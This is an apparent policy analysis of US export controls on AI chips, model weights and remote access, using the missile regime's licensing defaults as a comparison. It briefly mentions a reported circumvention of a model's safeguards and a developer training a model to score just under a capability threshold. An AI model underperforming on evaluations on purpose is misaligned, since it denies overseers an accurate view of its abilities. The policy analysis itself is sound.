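Seven of these nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips. Officials would have been unlikely to reach the same number so often if they had weighed each buyer's needs and risks separately. The repeated number looks like a limit on how many chips each buyer can get from each supplier, though the January rule contains no such figure. In one application, Nvidia had asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. Case-by-case review seems to have reduced the size of sales here more than it excluded customers.

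Nvidia filed the Tencent application on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before BIS changed the default. The announcement was enough to prompt this very large request, so companies evidently act on what they expect officials to do, without waiting for the regulation to change.

Even if every approved chip were the slower H200, the chips would have a combined TPP of about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times the Diffusion rule's three-year cap for a middle-group country such as India. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres with validated status could have imported more on top of the cap. But China would have faced a presumption of denial for all of these chips under the rule.

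Very few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. BIS's tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. The records are therefore good evidence of what officials were willing to allow, but not of how much computing power China gained.

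The committee objected to several of the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule excludes military end users as the export regulations define them, and being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself make a company a military end user.

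The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. The Commerce Department defended its process by citing the additional security requirements that applicants must meet to qualify for case-by-case review. Those requirements depend heavily on information that the exporter gets from the buyer. If an intermediary lied about where the chips were going, laboratory tests of the chips would not reveal it.

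### November 2026: computing power rented abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls. BIS repeated that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing without any chip entering China.

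BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are for a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

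The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s or 334 B200s would exceed it. Data centres that work together as one network count as a single site, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips among linked buildings. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and BIS does not regard these systems as the same kind of threat.

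The licence requirement also applies if a data centre changes its customers later. An operator that imported chips for local banks would need a licence before using them to provide that much computing power to a Chinese AI company. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

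Whether a licensing default makes a rule stricter depends on what it replaces. Case-by-case review tightens the rules here, because companies previously needed no licence to rent out the computing power. It loosened the rules for the H200 in January, because it replaced a presumption of denial.

BIS will apply a default that other parts of the government wrote. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the government's new official term for AI, following an executive order.)

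### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and it can add others. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without these licences, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for them.

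In its overview of the rule, BIS specifies case-by-case review for data centres that serve Chinese customers, but gives no default for ordinary applications from the five countries. This matters to a Malaysian company with only local customers, because it would mainly face a delay under a presumption of approval, but under case-by-case review it might have to show that the chips were unlikely to be diverted.

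The same rule restored older licence requirements for three groups of countries, after the Diffusion rule had replaced those requirements with a worldwide system. One of the groups, Country Group D:4, is BIS's list of countries of concern for missile technology. It includes much of the Middle East, and the American catch-all rule for longer-range missiles and drones applies to it. BIS therefore uses a list drawn up for missiles to decide where AI chip exports need a licence.

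BIS also warned that it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. A company's access to chips could therefore depend on how well its government polices other companies.

### A presumption for chip factories

The November rule tightened another presumption, about what kind of chip a factory is making. Chip designers often send their designs to an outside factory, which may not know what the finished product is for. Under an earlier BIS rule, the factory must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips for data centres. The designer or the factory can overcome the presumption in several ways, for example if BIS has approved the designer.

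BIS has left fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is controlled when its designer is based in, or owned from, a country to which advanced chips need an export licence. This presumption decides whether a licence is necessary, before anyone considers whether to grant it, so it is not a licensing default. But it deals with doubt in much the same way as a presumption of denial, because the factory has to treat a chip as controlled if nobody can establish what it is for.

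### One company's request under the current rules

Suppose a Chinese internet company with no known military links wants to use 1,000 advanced chips to train a language model. The licensing default depends on the type of chip, the location and who owns the equipment.

| Request | Starting point |
|---|---|
| H200s shipped from the United States to its data centre in China, with all the certifications | Case-by-case review |
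| The same H200s without the certifications | Presumption of denial |
| B200s for its data centre in China | Presumption of denial |
| H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| H200s or B200s that a Malaysian company would import and rent to it | Case-by-case review |

The company faces a presumption of denial if it buys the faster chip, the B200, but the more favorable case-by-case review if it rents B200s in someone else's building. The Malaysian operator can check what its customer is doing and cut off access, which a chip exporter cannot easily do after a sale. But the company could finish training its model before anyone intervened, and would then have the weights.

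If the company rented only 500 H200s, and the data centre had no other customers of this kind, the combined TPP would be about 7.9 million, which is below the remote-access threshold. The Chinese customer would therefore not trigger a licence requirement. The operator would still need a licence to import the chips into Malaysia, and BIS could ask at that point who would use them.

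## Should control tiers for AI carry different licensing defaults?

A presumption of denial makes sense when one bad export could do far more harm than the sale does good, and officials cannot reliably identify the dangerous buyers. These conditions fit the weights of the most capable closed AI models better than they fit chips, and much better than they fit access to a model over the internet. A government would still have to keep the stricter tier small and revise it often.

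### When does a default decide the outcome?

Suppose an export brings a benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of leading to serious misuse, which would do harm *H*. The expected harm is *pH*, so officials should approve the export if *pH* is less than *B*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *B*/*H*.

For illustration only, the cut-off is 20 per cent if the harm would be 5 times the benefit, and 0.5 per cent if it would be 200 times the benefit.

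Officials can often tell whether the risk from a buyer is above 20 per cent, but rarely whether it is above 0.5 per cent. A buyer who won't say where the goods are going may well exceed the higher threshold. The lower one is harder to judge because the evidence about a buyer with a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous looks much like the evidence about one with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 companies apply for the same item and 200 of them plan serious misuse. A background check flags 70 per cent of those 200 and 5 per cent of the other 9,800.

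| Result of the check | Dangerous | Harmless | Risk per applicant | If the cut-off is 20% | If the cut-off is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 140 | 490 | 22% | Refuse | Refuse |
| No warning | 60 | 9,310 | 0.64% | Approve | Refuse |

Officials should follow the result of the check on every application under the higher cut-off, but refuse every application under the lower one. If the check caught 77 per cent of the dangerous companies instead of 70, however, the risk after a clean result would fall just below 0.5 per cent, and officials should approve more than 9,000 applications. No agency is likely to know its detection rate that precisely, since it seldom learns about the misuse it missed, so in practice the outcome of most of these cases depends on the default.

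The default should usually be refusal, because wrongly approving a high-risk export is likely to lose more than wrongly refusing a low-risk one. If the harm would be 200 times the benefit, *B*, refusing an export with a true risk of 0.1 per cent forgoes an expected net gain of 0.8*B*, while approving one with a true risk of 3 per cent brings an expected net loss of 5*B*.

A large potential harm does not by itself justify a presumption of denial. If only one applicant in 10,000 were dangerous, the expected harm would be 2 per cent of the benefit, and officials should approve nearly everyone. The presumption makes sense only for a group of buyers in which the risk is not negligible, so officials have reason to consider who is buying as well as what is being bought.

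The rule also explains why the MTCR requires a compelling reason. If the benefit doubles, the lower cut-off rises to 1 per cent, and the companies with a clean check then pass.

*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) treats many legal decisions, including prohibitions, as tests of whether the evidence exceeds a set strength. Here, strength is the ratio of how likely a clean check is for a harmless company to how likely it is for a dangerous one. The ratio in the example is about 3.2, but the 0.5 per cent cut-off requires about 4.

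Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2011) argues that the right standard of proof for liability balances the harmful conduct it deters against the harmless conduct it discourages. Applied to licensing, this means the 10,000 applicants are not a fixed group, because a stricter default would keep away some of the 200 dangerous applicants and probably many of the 9,800 harmless ones. The effect on harmless applicants is easy to find in American licensing, where missile-related applications doubled after a default changed in 2000. It is harder to show that a stricter default deters dangerous buyers, because they can lie or smuggle instead of giving up.

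### Copying cannot be undone

A government cannot recall model weights once they have been exported, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's help, modify it and pass it on. A government that regrets a sale of chips can still stop the next shipment, and the chips already sold will fall behind newer ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), now rescinded, warned cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model created "a substantial risk" of an unlicensed export, because digital weights are so easy to move.

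Every extra copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. Suppose a developer kept its weights at one site in each of the Diffusion rule's 18 close partner countries, and each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of theft per year. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30 per cent. A single theft would give the thief all the weights, whereas a thief who broke into one of 18 chip warehouses would get only the chips stored there.

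The risk that model weights will be copied is a better argument for a strict licensing default when the aim is to prevent misuse than when it is to preserve a national lead. Models date quickly, so stolen weights soon lose their value to a rival trying to catch up. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen will be just as useful for that purpose in three years.

Copying also makes any control harder to maintain. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that those restrictions failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy, and concludes that model weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that experts can carry their knowledge to other countries, which weakens such controls over time.

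### What if buyers can get a similar model elsewhere?

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Export law largely exempts published material, and so did the Diffusion rule, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. A presumption of denial on a closed model achieves little if the refused buyer can download an equally good open one.

In the decision rule, *H* should therefore include only the harm that the export adds. If 90 per cent of the dangerous buyers could get an equivalent model elsewhere, a harm of 200 times the benefit would shrink to 20 times, and the cut-off would rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent. (This assumes that the benefit stays the same. It would probably fall too, since honest buyers could also go elsewhere.)

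Refusals can also drive buyers away permanently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that demand could move to less transparent suppliers, much as American critics of the MTCR say buyers turned to Chinese drones. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built despite decades of alliance with the United States.

The best reply is to limit the presumption of denial to closed models that are clearly ahead of every open one, because no other supplier can replace those, at least for a while. Once an open model catches up, the government should drop the presumption, which by then only costs the country's own companies sales.

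China may also become a less open supplier. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Brussels Times' *China to heavily restrict AI export* (2026) describes a wider list of 40 technologies, of which 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need official approval. This system also has two tiers, but the upper one is a ban rather than a presumption of denial. The ministry had not formally adopted the measures by mid-October, but companies already had to declare exports of the listed technologies. It is unclear how far the controls would apply to models that anyone can download.

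### Access without an export

Most people who use an advanced AI model never hold a copy of its weights. They send questions to a computer the developer controls, so a presumption of denial for exports of weights does not affect a foreign user who gets the same answers through a website.

The United States tried to control access directly in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export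 controls to models and access "unprecedented".

It is unclear whether the law allows this. When a foreign user queries a model on an American server, the software stays in the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the question of whether the developer has exported anything. Specialists told the Miami Herald that the export regulations do not control remote access. An Anthropic customer has sued over the order.

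An article in Just Security argues that existing law already covers a chatbot's answers if they contain controlled information. A detailed design for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it comes from a leaked document or a chatbot.

Remote access makes a presumption of denial for weights less useful, but it also supports separate defaults. A developer can monitor how remote customers use a model, block suspicious requests and close accounts, none of which it can do after handing over the weights. Remote access therefore carries less risk per customer, and a government can be more lenient about it. China's draft makes the same distinction, covering the placement of a restricted model on computers abroad but excluding access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

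### Predictability, and thresholds that age

Companies can plan for a licensing default if they know in advance which one applies. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content officials decide afterwards. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

The MTCR combines a rule, the threshold of a 500 kg payload and 300 km range, with a standard, whether there is a compelling reason to approve the export. Vaddi and Craft argue in a CSIS article that clear guidance on when exporters can overcome the presumption of denial makes reviews more efficient. For AI, a published presumption with published exceptions would be easier to plan around than the current open-ended review of H200 sales to China.

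A rule will catch some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. The drone dispute took about thirty years to become serious, but an AI threshold could cause the same trouble much sooner.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than a twentieth of the Diffusion rule's threshold for weights. Developers may also improve models in ways that a count of training operations doesn't capture. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that the American rules assume larger training runs will remain the main source of better models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that smaller models are becoming more valuable for specific jobs without the most advanced chips.

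Ford thought about this problem in cyberspace policy, where the State Department tried to develop norms that defined irresponsible behaviour by its effects rather than by the tool a government used. The equivalent for AI would be to test what a model can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an international agreement that would require new models to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. But a developer could train a model to score just under the limit.

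Another way to slow a policy's ageing is to limit it to existing products. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted its H200 policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. A chip launched later does not qualify merely because it falls below the performance limits.

Any control list needs a threshold, whatever its licensing default, so none of this is a reason to prefer case-by-case review. But a bad threshold does more damage under a presumption of denial. Correcting one can also take longer when other countries have to agree. BIS can rewrite a rule in weeks, while the United States spent more than two years failing to persuade the MTCR's partners to adopt a single speed threshold for drones. If an international AI regime decided by consensus, its thresholds could be several generations of models out of date.

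### Can a default resist pressure?

In case-by-case review, officials must weigh the value of a sale, which the exporter can state to the nearest dollar, against the risk of misuse, for which they can usually offer only a rough probability. A presumption of denial offsets the advantage that the definite number has in this comparison.

A licensing default protects a licensing officer better than it restrains a president. Donald Trump announced the H200 sales five weeks before BIS changed the default for them. In June 2026 the government went in one day from requiring no licence for Anthropic's two models to requiring one for every foreign user. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law did not require one.

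Commercial influence can tighten controls as well as loosen them. According to Rasser, the June order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

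Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of advanced AI models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. A default written into law would be harder to change quickly, even when it needed correcting as the technology changes. Congress can also loosen controls, as the bill to end the MTCR presumption of denial for allies would do.

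A stated default has some use even if governments can change it. Without one, a government can become more lenient one licence at a time, and outsiders may not notice. BIS had to publish the new H200 policy, so anyone could read and criticise it, but the individual approvals stayed confidential until a committee chairman released them ten months later.

### The MTCR's four levels applied to AI

The MTCR has four starting points, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

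| MTCR level | Nearest counterpart in AI | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Production facilities | Machines for making advanced chips; unpublished training methods and data | Refusal |
| Complete Category I systems and major subsystems | Weights of the most capable closed models; very large clusters of chips | Strong presumption of denial |
| Any item for a buyer who intends to deliver weapons of mass destruction | Any model, chip or service for such a buyer | Strong presumption of denial |
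| Category II items | Smaller numbers of chips, less capable closed models, specialised data and software | Case-by-case review |

The licensing default in the third row works best. According to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, export controls already cover AI models, algorithms and training data meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and governments have clear guidance on when to refuse. Finding the buyers is harder, because software can be transferred without a physical shipment for customs officers to inspect.

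The fit is much less consistent in the top row. Chipmaking machines fit well because they can turn a buyer into a supplier, as a missile factory can. Training methods fit only in part, because researchers remember them when they change jobs and competitors may discover them independently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that securing today's algorithms and data would delay restricted projects at first but give no lasting assurance.

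Anyone who has a model's weights can make more copies at almost no cost, which is not true of a missile. By the MTCR's reasoning, weights therefore belong partly with Category I production facilities, whose export it bans outright. An absolute ban on exporting weights would go too far, though, because it would stop an American developer from running its model in its own data centre in London. Under the MTCR, interceptors that stay under American command abroad do not count as exports. An AI regime could treat weights that stay under the developer's control the same way, provided that the site was well protected against theft.

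The division between systems and components also fails for chips, because a buyer could combine many orders from the fourth row into a cluster that belongs in the second. To prevent this, an AI regime would need quantity limits, like the caps in the Diffusion rule.

The MTCR's "specially designed" test is also hard to apply to AI, because hardly anything in AI has only one function. Brockmann notes that basic machine-learning algorithms have too many uses to meet the usual legal tests, even when the finished model is a controlled item. Data that an arms maker has collected and labelled for one weapon is easier to classify.

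The MTCR's safeguards are designed for physical objects. An inspector can confirm that a drone is still in its hangar, but finding an AI model's original file on the right server doesn't show whether anyone has copied it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation finds the MTCR's advice on transfers of knowledge brief and often ineffective, and proposes adding a third category to the Annex for such transfers.

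### Other ways to separate the tiers

Tiers could differ in what companies and governments must report, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chips suit this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares them with nuclear material, noting that both have civil and military uses, require heavy investment, come from a few suppliers and can be counted. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) favour limits on AI development that outsiders can verify and audit.

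Reporting could reveal what a country builds for itself, but it would be slow to set up. The nuclear inspection system took decades. Reporting also cannot reveal a secret copy of a model's weights. Officials reviewing license applications would still need a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear, so reporting can improve a licensing default but cannot replace it.

Tiers based on the recipient have an advantage under the decision rule because they separate buyers by level of risk. The Diffusion rule did this with countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares the rule's tiers to classes of travel, with China excluded altogether. As in the theft example, a country with a trustworthy government can still have a poorly secured data centre, and a leak from there is as harmful as a leak from anywhere else. Recipient tiers suit chips better than weights, because a thief has to physically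 carry chips away.

A third option is to presume approval for buyers who meet security conditions. The Diffusion rule would have let companies from the 18 close partner countries receive controlled weights without an individual licence at sites that met security standards, including many sites outside those countries. The Commerce Secretary moved towards something similar in the June 2026 episode. Two weeks after the original order, the Secretary decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

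Conditions reduce *p* directly, so officials do not need to estimate it as precisely. They work if someone can check them and act on a breach. A data centre operator can do that for customers who rent computing power, and a developer can do it for customers who use its model remotely. Once a buyer has a copy of the weights, the government can bring a legal claim over a breach but cannot get the model back. Presumed approval with conditions is therefore the better default for remote access and for most chip sales to low-risk countries. For weights, the same conditions make more sense as the minimum a buyer must meet before officials consider an exception to the presumption of denial.

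### Has anyone proposed an MTCR for AI?

In the foreword to Speier's history, Van Diepen predicts that new non-proliferation arrangements are much more likely to be nonbinding coalitions like the MTCR than formal treaties. If so, the MTCR would be a natural model for AI, but few proposals from 2025 and 2026 mention it, and none appears to recommend its two licensing defaults.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to naming the Missile Technology Control Regime as a precedent, listing it in a footnote among comparable regimes. The paper's main proposal is a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would build on the American chip controls.

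Other writers prefer different precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars draw on civil aviation, climate science and particle physics as well as arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, models its approach to securing AI chips and model weights on the controls for fissile material and for chemical and biological weapons.

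The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses, is more similar to the MTCR. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a possible starting point for coordinating controls on computing power, but one that would have to be much stronger. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Wassenaar's 2013 decision to list "intrusion software", a category of hacking tools, as the nearest precedent for international export controls on a type of software.

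Some proposals imply a default without adopting the MTCR's terms. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that advances AI capabilities, which goes well beyond a presumption against exporting the results.

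Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told CyberScoop that a regime should control where advanced chips go and license the data centres that train models, but give participating countries easier access to very capable models for peaceful purposes. That easier access would be closer to a presumption of approval for members, which the MTCR has never offered. In a law journal article, Cremean (2026) argues for narrowly written AI export controls that officials balance against other interests, which seems most like case-by-case review.

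Brockmann's suggestion comes closest to a system of tiers with different defaults, but it sorts by use rather than by item. Governments would state which military and security uses of AI should trigger export controls, and which of those uses deserve especially restrictive treatment. Brockmann gives fully autonomous weapons as an example of a use that might belong in the stricter group. After many years of discussion, governments have not agreed on what else belongs there.
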